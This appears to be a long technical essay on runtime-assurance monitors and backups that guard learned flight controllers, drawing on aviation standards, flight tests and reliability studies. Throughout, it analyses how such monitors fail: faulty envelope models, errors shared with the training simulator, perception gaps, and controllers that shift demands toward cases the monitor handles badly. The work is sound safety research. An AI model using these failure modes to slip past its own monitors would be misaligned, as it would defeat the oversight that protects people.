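| Will the controller hold fire when a friendly aircraft crosses its path? | High: an error could kill someone | High: the monitor does not watch for this |
| At what height must the backup take over? | None: there is no backup | High: an error could cost the aircraft, so a separate model is better |

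Runtime assurance reduces how accurate the training simulator must be, but increases how accurate the models of the backup and monitor must be. The trade can be worthwhile because those models take less work to validate. A learning algorithm may try any combination of speed, height and attitude that earns a reward, so a simulator that has to predict its safety must be accurate across all of them. The backup flies one known manoeuvre from a limited range of starting conditions, and test pilots can fly that manoeuvre repeatedly and compare the results with the model. The monitor must also predict the effect of the learned controller's next command, but only for the fraction of a second before its next check.

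### Standards that relax the rules for a guarded component

Aviation and defence authorities already let designers check a component less when an independent safeguard backs it up. The most direct example for aircraft is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), published by the standards body ASTM International. It allows runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which designers show before flight that each piece of hardware and software meets its requirements. The committee wrote it for unmanned aircraft. ASTM lists the 2021 edition, which replaced one from 2017, as active.

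The guarded component is called a "complex function", a term that covers machine learning, commercial products whose source code is unavailable, and anything else that has not gone through accepted aerospace processes. ASTM expects that designers will also be able to upgrade such a component after certification with few changes to the approval. Designers could then retrain a learned controller without starting certification again.

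Designers instead apply the rigour to the parts around the complex function: the monitor, the switch, the backup, and an input manager that checks incoming data. They must develop these parts to the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires. They must also quantify delays from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and ensure that the system detects and handles failures of the override's own parts. The backup may use only data that is already assured or has passed the input manager's checks.

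Designers must also work out where the override is effective. ASTM defines its coverage as

$$D_{\mathrm{RTA}}=\Bigl(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Bigr)\cap\Bigl(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Bigr)$$

Here D_RFᵢ is the set of operating points at which designers can assure in advance that backup i keeps the system safe or restores the lost function, and D_Mⱼ is the set at which they can assure that monitor j detects misbehaviour. Suppose the monitor works wherever the aircraft carries a terrain map, and the pull-up works at any speed above 80 m/s. The coverage is then flight above 80 m/s over mapped ground, and designers must ensure that the system operates nowhere else. The case for a cheaper simulator holds only within that coverage. If a programme let the aircraft fly below 80 m/s, only the learned controller's own behaviour would protect it, and the training simulator would matter as much as it would without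 runtime assurance.

ASTM recommends against using runtime assurance "as a substitute for poor complex function design or implementation", which counts against the argument. The recommendation is not binding, and it covers the complex function rather than the simulator that trained it. But a controller that has learned to fly turns the wing cannot sustain is hard to call well designed, so a programme that used an override to excuse a crude simulator would go against the spirit of the advice.

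Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the drafting group, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing, the German Aerospace Center and elsewhere, explained their reasoning in the paper *ASTM F3269* while ASTM was still balloting the text. They held that the parts of the override must have the same assurance level as the function they constrain. If the learned function would need level A, the most demanding in civil aviation, so would the monitor and the backup. The published standard leaves the level to the safety assessment, but it recommends basing it on the hazards of the complex function failing, which will often lead to the same level.

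Nagarajan and colleagues also warn that it is "easy to misconstrue" runtime assurance as a way of certifying a complex flight controller. They say the override makes the operation safe by bounding the controller, which remains uncertified. Drawing on earlier work on autopilots, they add that officials need not treat the controller as a complete black box and can give partial credit for assurance work already done on it. By that reasoning, a well-validated training simulator could earn a programme some credit, which would be a reason to spend more on the simulator.

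Under the Pentagon's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, how much less can be asked of the simulator depends on how severe a mishap could be. The current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), incorporates Change 1 of 27 September 2023, but the software tables discussed here date from the May 2012 edition. Safety engineers seldom have a sound way to estimate the probability that software will fail, so under the 2012 edition they instead combine the severity of the possible mishap with the degree of control the software has over the hardware. The resulting criticality index sets the minimum amount of checking.

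| Software control category | Catastrophic mishap | Critical mishap | Marginal mishap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no planned, safe intervention is possible | Index 1 | Index 1 | Index 3 |
| 2: an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene | Index 1 | Index 2 | Index 3 |
| 3: something else must complete the command, with redundant independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition | Index 2 | Index 3 | Index 4 |

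At index 1, a programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 it need not analyse the code, and at index 3 it need not analyse the design either. At index 4 it need only carry out safety testing. Two further categories cover software that only informs people and software that has no bearing on safety.

A learned controller flying alone belongs in category 1, and a single independent override would move it to category 2. If the possible mishap is catastrophic, the index is 1 in both categories. Catastrophic mishaps include any death and any loss of $10 million or more, so this applies to every crewed fighter and to any uncrewed one worth that much. A cheaper drone that could not kill or permanently disable anyone might cause only a critical mishap, and there one override moves the index from 1 to the less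 demanding 2. That reduction is useful for a neural network, because its code reveals little about how it will behave. To get the same reduction when the possible mishap is catastrophic, a programme needs to reach category 3, with more than one independent mechanism for each hazardous condition.

The override must still meet the full requirements. Nothing backs up its software, so on a plain reading that software falls in category 1. If the programme leaves index 1 tasks unfinished, it must record the contribution to risk as high, and the programme manager must either pay for the work or ask for formal acceptance of a high risk.

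*MIL-STD-882E* also ranks the ways of dealing with a hazard. Designers should eliminate the hazard if they can, and otherwise try to reduce the risk by altering the design. If that is not feasible, they should use engineered features, which include overrides. Retraining a controller in a better simulator is arguably a design alteration, so if the programme can afford it, a safety official would have grounds to ask for the better simulator before giving credit for the override.

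European rules leave room for this argument in two places. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) provides for "safety risk mitigation" in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. An applicant who cannot fully explain or assure a learned function may need to add protection against the residual risk, such as a monitor with a conventional backup. EASA's rules for drones in its "specific" category also scale the requirements for development, maintenance and operation to the risk of a particular mission. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German study of low-altitude cargo drones that uses runtime assurance to limit that risk. If the drone crosses the boundary of its permitted area, the override ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area. This keeps the assessed risk low, so the requirements for the rest of the aircraft stay low too.

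### The case that engineers make for guarded controllers

Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, developed such a design under a Pentagon research programme. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) makes the learned component responsible for performance and the surrounding architecture responsible for safety. Certification of flight software normally requires evidence that the program does what its requirements specify and nothing else. Developers cannot provide this evidence for a neural network because nobody can trace its code back to the designers' intentions. The network may therefore behave in ways they did not intend, but in Cofer's words the architecture "ensures that there is no impact on system safety".

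In the Collins demonstration, a neural network used camera images to estimate how far an aircraft moving along a runway was from the centre line, and the steering relied on that estimate. Monitors made their own estimates from satellite navigation, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and could slow or stop the aircraft. The engineers deliberately trained the network poorly, using only morning images, and then ran it at four in the afternoon. When it performed badly, a monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. A monitor also had to intervene when they ran another network, trained on afternoon images, at noon.

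This comes close to testing the argument about simulators, because the fault lay in the training material and the monitors did not depend on that material. The fault still had consequences, since an aircraft that stops on a runway blocks it. The designers added the order to slow down partly to make such stops rarer. Cofer raises a broader doubt about whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. If they cannot, the override only moves the difficult verification work from the network to the monitors and backups.

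NASA researchers set stricter conditions. Neogi, Young and Dill, in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, list five:

- Engineers can state clearly the safety properties they want to monitor.
- The monitors are independent of the system they watch and interfere with it as little as possible.
- Engineers can demonstrate that the monitors check those properties correctly.
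- Conventional methods are enough to assure the monitors and the architecture to the required level.
- The monitors have a higher assurance level than the system they watch.

The system must also have an action that returns it to a safe state or keeps it in one, and that action needs the same assurance that the monitored function would otherwise have needed. The researchers note that certification authorities do not usually give credit for runtime assurance.

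The team applied the idea to a small drone with a commercial autopilot. The override could order the drone to hover, return to its launch point, or land. From more than 90,000 possible software test cases, the team identified 472 relevant failures, or 92 after removing duplicates. It ran all 92 using flight logs and a flight simulation tool, fixed the design errors it found, and ran the 92 again. Evidence for an override can therefore depend on simulation too.

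Neogi and colleagues propose judging an override by its "assurance efficacy", the reduction it brings in the risk from a particular hazard. They warn against adding these reductions together, because the override that lowers total risk most may do less about the hazard that could kill someone than another would. They also doubt that engineers can put reliable numbers on the risks of systems still being designed. A programme that wants to relax its simulator requirements likewise has to make the case hazard by hazard, since a large reduction in the risk of hitting the ground does not justify a poor model of other aircraft.

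The most formal case comes from work for the Air Force Research Laboratory. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, examined how a neural network controller might satisfy MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria. Their override is a filter based on control barrier functions. They write the usual argument for an aircraft's safety as

$$C_v\wedge V_v\ \therefore\ V_p$$

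and the argument with runtime assurance as

$$C'_v\wedge R_v\wedge V'_v\ \therefore\ V_p$$

Here Cᵥ and Vᵥ are the properties that engineers must verify in the controller and the vehicle, and Vₚ is the set of safety properties that the aircraft must have. The symbol ∴ means "therefore" and marks a well-supported conclusion rather than a logical proof. With an override, engineers must also verify its properties, Rᵥ, but the new controller and vehicle properties, C′ᵥ and V′ᵥ, may be easier to verify than Cᵥ and Vᵥ.

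In the two sections of the handbook they studied, Rowanhill and colleagues found two criteria that were impractical to satisfy by checking the network directly. One requires engineers to evaluate the software to ensure it does not contribute to hazardous events, and the other requires a plan to verify all the control system's functions. The researchers built a structured argument that the filter's output is safe even when the network's is not. This argument satisfies the criterion on hazardous events only for hazards that the filter's constraints rule out.

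The argument requires 51 pieces of evidence, including proofs that the filter can satisfy all its constraints at once, expert reviews, and analyses of unusual cases. To show that the model of the aircraft's motion is good enough, engineers need results from a higher-fidelity simulation and checks that this simulation is valid. The network goes largely without direct verification, but the programme still needs credible simulation to support the filter.

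### From the controller to its simulator

These engineers make claims about the controller and the architecture around it. Cofer argues that a network can contain unknown faults without endangering the aircraft. Neogi and colleagues explain when an override can reduce the risk from a system that designers cannot fully assure. Rowanhill and colleagues argue that an airworthiness official could accept evidence about a filter in place of some evidence about a network. None of them argues that the simulator used to train a controller needs less credibility. That claim is mostly an inference from the claim about certification.

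A training simulator appears in neither line of the notation above, but a programme may use one to support the claims about the controller. If the programme has to make fewer of those claims, the simulator has less to support. An official who would accept a commercial autopilot without engineering records, as ASTM's standard allows, has little reason to insist on a simulator's records.

The argument is weaker than it looks because operational testers, unlike airworthiness officials, have to assess how well an aircraft fights. If they measure its performance in flight, they may not need to know much about the training simulator. But if they rely on simulation instead, they need a credible model, and the runtime assurance override doesn't provide one.

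The inference is also flawed because a simulator's accuracy matters even when no official asks to see the simulator. If it misrepresents the wing, the developer will get a controller that misjudges its turns, and will then face interrupted flights and retraining. Accepting these may be sensible when better aerodynamic data would cost more, but that is a commercial judgement and has no bearing on whether the simulator is credible.

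A careful official could accept a limited form of the argument through the Navy's option of accreditation with limitations. The accreditation might cover the training of controllers that fly only with a named version of the monitor and backup, only within the coverage their designers have computed, and only for the hazards they prevent. It would also require evidence for the override from outside the training simulator. If the programme later removed the monitor or let the aircraft fly outside that coverage, the accreditation would no longer apply and the simulator would have to meet the full requirement.

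## The models on which the safety envelope rests

If an official accepts a crude training simulator because an override guards the controller, the evidence for the override has to come from another source. Flight tests can supply some of it, but engineers cannot fly an aircraft through every state from which the backup might have to recover, so they compute the safety envelope from a model and use flights to correct it. The model has to represent the aircraft's motion, the backup's manoeuvre, the delay before that manoeuvre takes effect, disturbances such as wind, and errors in the sensors. The evidence for an override can therefore be independent of the training simulator, but it usually still depends on some simulation.

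### What a wrong figure costs

In the altitude example, the monitor switches at 450 m, and the aircraft levels out at

$$z_{\min}=450-vt-\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A descent rate v of 100 m/s, a delay t of 0.5 seconds and an upward acceleration a of 20 m/s² give a lowest altitude of 150 m, exactly the floor. Suppose the engineers leave the switch at 450 m, but one of their figures is wrong.

| What the model gets wrong | Lowest height |
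|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 m |
| The aircraft pulls up at 15 m/s², not 20 | 67 m |
| The delay is 1.0 second, not 0.5 | 100 m |
| Both of these | 17 m |
| The descent rate is 105 m/s when the sensors report 100 | 122 m |
| The altimeter reads 30 m too high | 120 m |

In every row except the top one, the aircraft drops below the floor even though the monitor, the switch and the backup all work as designed. Once the aircraft reaches 450 m at that descent rate, it makes no difference how well the learned controller was trained. Below 12.5 m/s², the aircraft would hit the ground.

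Errors in acceleration matter more at higher speeds. At 100 m/s, pulling up at 15 m/s² instead of 20 uses 83 m more altitude. At 200 m/s, the monitor switches at 1,250 m, but the weaker pull-up needs 1,433 m to level out, so the aircraft crashes. A model that engineers have checked only in shallow dives may therefore look adequate but fail in a steep one.

### A model that disagreed with the aircraft

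Flight tests of a Learjet in September 2018 show how large such errors can be. *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft* (Gahan, 2019) describes an experimental system for bombers and transports, which cannot pull up as hard as fighters. Up to 12.5 times a second, the system predicted five escape paths for the next 30 seconds: a climb straight ahead, climbing turns to either side, and level turns to either side. When all five led into the ground, it flew the one with the longest time to impact.

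The predictions came from a detailed model of the Learjet's position and rotation. To run it in flight, Gahan converted it into a version that needed 97% less computing time and agreed well with the original.

The model agreed much less well with the aircraft. In 120 trials the test team triggered an escape by hand and measured the largest distance between the predicted path and the one the Learjet flew. The team had hoped for less than 100 feet and would have accepted 300. The error exceeded 300 feet in 117 trials, and the largest was 6,568 feet. In 54 trials the aircraft both climbed and turned less well than predicted, which put it closer to the terrain. In 44 it did better on both counts, and in the other 22 the danger would have depended on the shape of the ground.

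The team found two likely causes. The Learjet's automatic trim moves part of the tail to reduce the load on it, but the prediction assumed that this part stayed still. Nobody on the project knew about the feature until the flights had begun. In 88% of the trials, the aircraft also drifted downwind of its predicted path, even though the prediction corrected for wind. The simple engine model may have added to the error, but the team did not investigate it. Comparing the two versions of the model could not have exposed the trim, because neither included it.

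### When the simulator and the envelope share a mistake

With an override in place, a crash into the ground usually requires two errors. The learned controller must fly to the edge of the safety envelope, and the envelope must be wrong there. A common-cause error is a single mistake that produces both.

Suppose the training simulator and the envelope model each have a 1 in 100 chance of overstating the wing's lift in a steep dive. If separate teams built them from separate data, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. If both take their lift values from the same aerodynamic table, the chance is 1 in 100. If only one error in ten comes from a shared source, the chance is still about 1 in 900.

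These figures still make the shared table look better than it is, because training does not visit states at random. If the table makes late pull-ups look safe, the controller will learn to make them and will keep returning to the part of the envelope that is wrong. A shared sensor model can cause the same problem. If both models assume that the altimeter reads correctly in a steep bank, the controller will learn to rely on a false height and the monitor will accept it.

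Designers can introduce this dependence without copying a table. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) studies an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow the centre line of a runway. The researchers' software ran the whole system repeatedly in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator, and built a statistical map of the conditions in which each of two networks performed well. They then turned such results into rules for a runtime monitor, which chooses between the two networks and switches to a conventional fallback if neither is good enough. The networks had already been trained, so the researchers did not use the same simulator for training and for the monitor. But if X-Plane draws the runway unrealistically in low sun, the monitor may select a network in those conditions on the basis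 of misleading tests.

The same issue affects how engineers add up their safety margins. For a small drone, NASA engineers calculated the height to keep above the terrain as

$$B=N+\sqrt{D^2+T^2}$$

where N allows for navigation error, D for errors in the terrain map and T for errors in the predicted path. If these are 10, 30 and 40 m, the buffer is 60 m. Plain addition would give 80 m. The square root is justified if the map and the prediction err independently, since both are then unlikely to be at their worst together. Where one mistake could cause two errors, engineers should add them in full.

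### One manoeuvre for a few seconds

Supporters of runtime assurance can reply that the envelope model only has to predict one manoeuvre over a few seconds. It can also be conservative, since an aircraft that recovers higher than predicted is in no danger.

The NASA drone project, described in *Small UAV automatic ground collision avoidance system design considerations* (Sorokowski, 2015), supports this view. The drone had three escape manoeuvres, a straight climb and a climbing turn to each side. In a passage that Gahan quotes, the NASA team concluded that such a system does not need a full simulation, and that engineers can find the necessary parameters "directly from a few simple flight tests". Gahan was not convinced, because the drone's own predicted paths contained errors, and he chose a more detailed model for the Learjet. Its predictions missed by hundreds of feet, more because nobody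 had checked some of the details in flight than because the model lacked detail. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a complex new model sometimes performs worse than the simple one it replaces.

The Learjet results favour short predictions. In one climb the prediction error stayed below 300 feet for the first 13 seconds but reached 754 feet after 30. The team also flew the system against a digital mountain, at a safe distance from real ground, with a 200-foot buffer added to the stored terrain. When the system updated its predictions 12.5 times a second, it cleared the mountain in every run and never needed to predict more than 16 seconds ahead. At slower update rates, some runs ended in simulated crashes.

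This success was partly luck, since the error could exceed a 200-foot buffer well within 16 seconds. The team also measured clearance from the stored map, so the test did not cover errors in the map itself. The argument from short predictions suits fighters better. In the altitude example, the recovery lasts five and a half seconds, so wind and trim have much less time to act.

### Paying for a margin

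Engineers who distrust a figure can assume a worse one. If the aircraft might pull up at only 15 m/s² and the delay might be a full second, the monitor should switch at

$$150+100\times1.0+\frac{100^2}{2\times15}\approx583\ \text{m}$$

The floor is then safe for every combination within those limits. But on a normal flight the aircraft levels out at 283 m, so the learned controller loses the use of 133 m of height in every such dive.

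A filter can include the same caution. A robust control barrier function has to satisfy its safety condition for every disturbance in a stated range. Take the filter from the altitude example, which ignores the delay, and suppose that the real acceleration can differ from the commanded one by up to 5 m/s². The filter can then count on only 15 m/s² from a full pull-up, so h becomes z − 150 − v²/30, and the condition on the command u becomes

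$$u\ \ge\ 5+15\left(1-\frac{\lambda h}{v}\right)$$

With λ = 0.5 per second and a descent rate of 100 m/s, the filter begins to require a pull-up at 750 m instead of 600, and a full one at 483 m instead of 400. The filter has to check only the worst disturbance. Hobbs and colleagues show that when there are several disturbances at once, checking the corners of their range is enough if the range has flat sides, as a box does. For monitors that simulate the recovery in flight, they suggest computing a reachable set, meaning all the states the aircraft might reach under any allowed disturbance. In the altitude example, the set of possible lowest points after a switch at 450 m runs from 17 to 150 m, so a monitor that used it would have switched earlier.

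The acceptable margin depends on the mission. In a 1995 study for the F-16's ground-collision system, pilots dived at the ground and triggered a recovery when they felt they had to. From this, designers concluded that pilots would not object to an automatic recovery that began less than 1.5 seconds before it was too late to miss the ground. In the altitude example, switching at 450 m leaves exactly 1.5 seconds, and switching at 583 m leaves 2.8. With a learned controller there is no pilot to object, but an early recovery will still take control from it in dives that a pilot would consider ordinary. The Swedish Air Force often flies its Gripen fighters low, and according to Gahan it was still working in 2019 to shrink the buffer in their ground-collision system.

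A wider range also does not protect against errors that no one thought to include. The Learjet team could have allowed for a weaker engine or a stronger wind, but had no reason to allow for a trim system it did not know about.

### Auto GCAS

Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, is the best evidence that engineers can get such a model right. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, Skoog's NASA briefing on its flight tests, divides the predicted recovery into three phases. The aircraft holds its course during a delay, then rolls wings-level and pulls up at 5 g, and finally climbs in a straight line. The model accounts for the aircraft's mass, stores and available thrust.

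Gahan reports that the developers derived this model from a detailed simulation of the F-16. They tuned the simpler model until its predictions matched the simulation's as closely as possible at chosen flight conditions, then added half a second to the delay to cover the remaining uncertainty.

Auto GCAS relies on a stored digital terrain map and does not sense the ground directly. The pilot loads the map before take-off, and in flight the system finds its position on the map from satellite and inertial navigation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It scans the map ahead of the aircraft and keeps the highest point at each distance. The map is a grid of heights, spaced about 90 m apart in one common version and 30 m in a finer one, so it may miss a sharp peak between two grid points. It may also omit a recently built mast. If the map puts a ridge 30 m too low, the aircraft clears it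 by 30 m less, as it would if the altimeter read 30 m too high.

The developers tested the backup extensively in flight. An experimental F-16 had already made over 2,500 automatic recoveries in a 22-year programme, with more than 40 evaluation pilots. The later tests that Skoog describes were to cover dives of up to 90 degrees, upright and inverted flight, and different loads under the wings. They were also meant to measure separately how much error came from navigation, the terrain map and the autopilot. The team planned to simulate every run before flying it, and to "collect data where sim is poor". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that this campaign took 141 flight hours and included about 1,600 recoveries. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* describes the last flight, in which the crew flew low over mountains to look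 for unwanted activations and reproduced typical F-16 accidents.

Even so, flight tests could not fully replace simulation. The crews were to begin with at least four seconds to spare and work down to no less than 1.5, so the plan did not include flying to the true edge of the envelope. They needed the high-fidelity simulation to predict how much time each run would leave. The tests could show that the predictions held in the conditions flown, but the developers relied on the model for the last second and a half.

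All this work was for one recovery manoeuvre on one type of aircraft. A programme that expects to save money on its training simulator has to count the cost of similar work on its backup. Some of that work will already be done if the aircraft has a proven recovery system, as the F-16 does.

Auto GCAS has a good record in service. Gahan counted seven aircraft and eight lives saved from 2014 to 2018, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page credits the system with 12 saves and 13 pilots. Flight tests suggested that it should prevent 98% of accidents in which an F-16 in working order flies into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) dates its arrival on the F-35 to 2019. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy is about to fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers. Their existing system tells the pilot to pull up, and its designers had to allow 1.3 seconds for the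 pilot to respond. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported in December that Israel's F-16s will also receive Auto GCAS soon.

These saves are weaker evidence for a learned controller than for a pilot. When a pilot faints, the cause is unrelated to the aerodynamic data behind the recovery model, so the pilot's failure is independent of any error in the envelope. If a controller were trained on the same data, its failures would not be independent of the envelope's errors.

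The system also has deliberate gaps in its protection. Its designers put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues list requirements that forbid a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or at an excessively high angle of attack, where the nose points well above the direction of flight. The system also may not act if a part it depends on has failed. Pilots can switch it off, or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. These rules are sensible with an alert pilot on board, who can still prevent a collision when the system does not act. Flying slowly and at high angles of attack can be useful in a dogfight, but a learned controller would have no protection there unless another monitor kept it out of those conditions.

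### Checking the model in flight

An override can also test its own model in flight. At each step, the monitor compares the aircraft's state with the states the model allowed. If it is not one of them, an assumption of the safety proof has failed, and the monitor can switch to the backup, widen its margins or end the mission. ModelPlex, developed by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, automatically derives such checks from the model used in the proof, so that the proof applies to the real system as long as the checks pass. Black-Box Simplex has no such check in its basic form. Mehmood and colleagues instead assume that the model is accurate, which they do not consider "overly burdensome" because conventional control theory makes the same assumption.

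The monitor can detect an error in the model too late for the backup to compensate. Suppose again that the aircraft can pull up at only 15 m/s² and that the monitor switches at 450 m. One second into the pull-up, the aircraft is descending at 85 m/s instead of the predicted 80. The monitor can easily detect the difference, but the backup is already pulling up as hard as it can, and the aircraft will still sink to 67 m. A check during ordinary flight might not reveal the problem earlier, because the learned controller may never have commanded a full pull-up.

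The aircraft could instead make one full pull-up at a safe height early in each flight. If it measured an acceleration of 15 m/s², the monitor could raise its switching height from 450 to 533 m before the mission began. This would catch a wrong weight or a badly loaded wing, but only a margin set in advance would help if a missile damaged the aircraft ten seconds before the dive.

Auto GCAS monitors its own integrity to stop faults like a broken navigation unit from making the aircraft roll upside down and pull toward the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe typical checks of this sort, such as watching for a regular signal from each component and rejecting readings outside a reasonable range. These checks would miss an aerodynamic table that is wrong by a quarter, because every component would be working.

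### What a monitor can sense

Avoiding the ground is unusually easy for a monitor because the ground stays still and engineers can map it beforehand, whereas a monitor that has to avoid other vehicles must first detect them. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certified Control* that in a conventional simplex architecture, the backup controller and the monitor rely on the same interpretation of the sensor data as the main controller. The safety argument therefore has to cover the software that produces this interpretation. In a self-driving car, that software is usually a large neural network that nobody can verify.

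Giving the monitor a simpler perception system of its own does not solve the problem. Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor in a car cannot at once be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent accidents across a wide range of conditions. Their example is a car driving through falling snow with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. If the monitor brakes only when more than 10% of the pulses return from something close, it will miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer, but if the threshold is lower, snowflakes will stop the car on an empty road. Software that can tell snow from motorcycles would fix both faults, but would probably be too complex to verify.

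In one proposed design, the main controller does the difficult work and the monitor checks the result. The controller selects lidar readings that show the road ahead is clear and sends them to the monitor with its command. The sensor digitally signs each reading, so the controller cannot invent one. The monitor then only has to confirm that the readings cover the path densely enough to rule out an obstacle above a certain size. Engineers therefore no longer have to trust the neural network, though they must still trust the sensors.

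This is harder to apply to air combat. A lidar pulse that travels 50 m along a road before it hits anything is direct evidence that those 50 m are clear. A fighter has to avoid aircraft that are kilometres away and may be trying to hide, and the absence of a radar return does not prove that the sky is empty. Friendly aircraft can broadcast their positions, which gives the monitor data that does not depend on the learned controller's sensors. For an enemy aircraft, the monitor may have only the radar and tracking software that the controller also uses. If that software loses the enemy, the controller may turn into the enemy's path, and the monitor will approve the turn.

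## How often the monitor is called on, and what that does to risk

Even an override with an accurate model and good sensors will occasionally fail, because its software may contain a rare fault or an actuator may jam. Each time the learned controller triggers the override, such a failure could cause an accident. A controller trained in a poor simulator can therefore make an aircraft more dangerous by triggering the override more often, even if the override is as reliable as before.

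### The hazard rate

A demand is an occasion on which the monitor has to act to prevent a hazard. The number of hazards per flight hour is

$$H = d\,q + u$$

where d is the number of demands per hour, q is the chance that the monitor and backup fail on a demand, and u is the hourly rate of hazards that the monitor does not cover. The monitor and the backup share one q because detection and recovery must both work, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also requires.

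If the target is, for illustration, one hazard per million hours and u is zero, the allowed value of q is the target divided by d. To show by testing that q is that low with 95% confidence, engineers need about 3/q demands in a row without a failure. If the true chance of failure were q, the probability of n successes in a row would be (1 − q)ⁿ, which drops below 5% when n reaches about 3/q.

| Demands per hour (d) | Highest allowed q | Failure-free demands needed |
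|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million |

In every row, it would take three million hours of ordinary flight for these demands to arise, because a controller that makes fewer demands also produces test cases more slowly. A low demand rate saves effort only if testers provoke the demands. The Auto GCAS campaign included about 1,600 recoveries in 141 flight hours. At that pace, 30,000 recoveries would take about 2,600 hours, which a large programme might manage, but three million would take one aircraft about 30 years of nonstop flying. Testers could run many of the cases on the ground, but the results would then depend on another simulation.

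*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) puts the practical limit of such testing at a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000. Reaching even that limit requires test cases that arise with the same frequencies as in real operation, and a reliable way to tell success from failure. Testing can just barely show that the monitor is reliable enough for the controller that makes one demand every hundred hours, and it falls far short for the one that makes a demand every hour.

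Safety engineers already use this kind of arithmetic for other equipment. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposes a similar calculation for learned software, based on an international standard for safety sensors. The calculation derives the acceptable failure probability from an hourly limit on dangerous failures and how often the system calls on the component.

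### How a poor simulator raises the demand rate

In the altitude example, the controller learned to wait until 400 m to pull up because its simulator overstated the pull-up acceleration. A correctly designed monitor switched to the backup at 450 m, so every such dive is a demand on the monitor. Suppose this controller makes one of these dives an hour, while a controller trained in a better simulator would need the monitor only once in a hundred hours. If both have the same monitor and backup, and q is 1 in 10,000, the second controller meets the target exactly. The first has one hazard every 10,000 hours, a hundred times the target rate.

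This weakens the premise that simulator errors affect only the controller's performance. An interrupted dive is a loss of performance, but it is also another occasion when the aircraft's safety depends entirely on the override. To keep the risk the same, the programme would have to make the override a hundred times more reliable, and proving that could easily cost more than getting better aerodynamic data.

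### Why q depends on the controller

The calculation above assumed that both controllers have the same q, but they generally will not, because a monitor and backup handle some demands better than others. Suppose the monitor and backup fail on 1 in 100,000 shallow dives and 1 in 1,000 steep ones. If 1% of the demands are steep dives, q is about 1 in 50,000. If half are steep dives, q is about 1 in 2,000, which is 25 times worse.

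A simulator error can shift the mix of demands in this way. A controller trained in the simulator that overstates acceleration pulls up 50 m too late at a descent rate of 100 m/s and 200 m too late at 200 m/s. If it would otherwise leave 60 m to spare, it would not trigger the monitor in the slower dive but would in the faster one. Most demands on the monitor would then come from fast dives, where recovery is also most sensitive to errors in the envelope's own model.

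Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, analysed this problem for any program with a separate checker. They define coverage as the chance that the checker catches a failure when one occurs, which for a complete override is 1 − q. They show that coverage is defined only for a specified program or range of possible programs. In principle, changing the program can move coverage anywhere between zero and one. Fixing a fault can even make the whole system less reliable, if the checker caught the original fault and the repair introduces one that it misses.

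They also warn against weighting the coverage measured in each kind of condition by how often that condition arises. Each condition should be weighted by its share of the failures. If steep dives make up 1% of an aircraft's dives but half of the demands on its monitor, weighting by how often each condition arises gives a q of 1 in 50,000 when the true figure is 1 in 2,000. The error can go in either direction, so this method cannot be relied on for a cautious estimate.

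In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) looked for the effect in a driving simulator. They trained a neural network to drive by reinforcement learning and saved it at five stages of training. The monitor used lidar and conventional software to detect obstacles, and braked when a collision was near. The researchers ran each version of the network through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, then repeated the drives with emergency braking enabled for the last two seconds before each crash. Each crash without the monitor counts as a demand, so d here is the number of these crashes per kilometre.

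| Traffic | Stage of training | Crashes per km without the monitor (d) | Share of crashes not prevented (q) | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.204 |

Between the second and fifth stages, the network became a safer driver, but the monitored car became more dangerous. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, and the remaining crashes were harder for the monitor to prevent. Combining the later network's crash rate with the monitor's earlier coverage would have underestimated the monitored car's crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic conditions.

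The car was unrealistically dangerous throughout, and the monitor was poor, missing a quarter of crashes. Terrosi and colleagues therefore present the result as proof only that the effect can occur, not that it is common. In normal traffic, the monitored car was still much safer at the fifth stage than at the first. But the result complicates the case for a better simulator, because better training can lower d and raise q at once. A programme that improves its simulator must therefore still measure the two together. The researchers call it "illusory" to think that engineers can assess a monitor once and reuse the figure each time the network changes.

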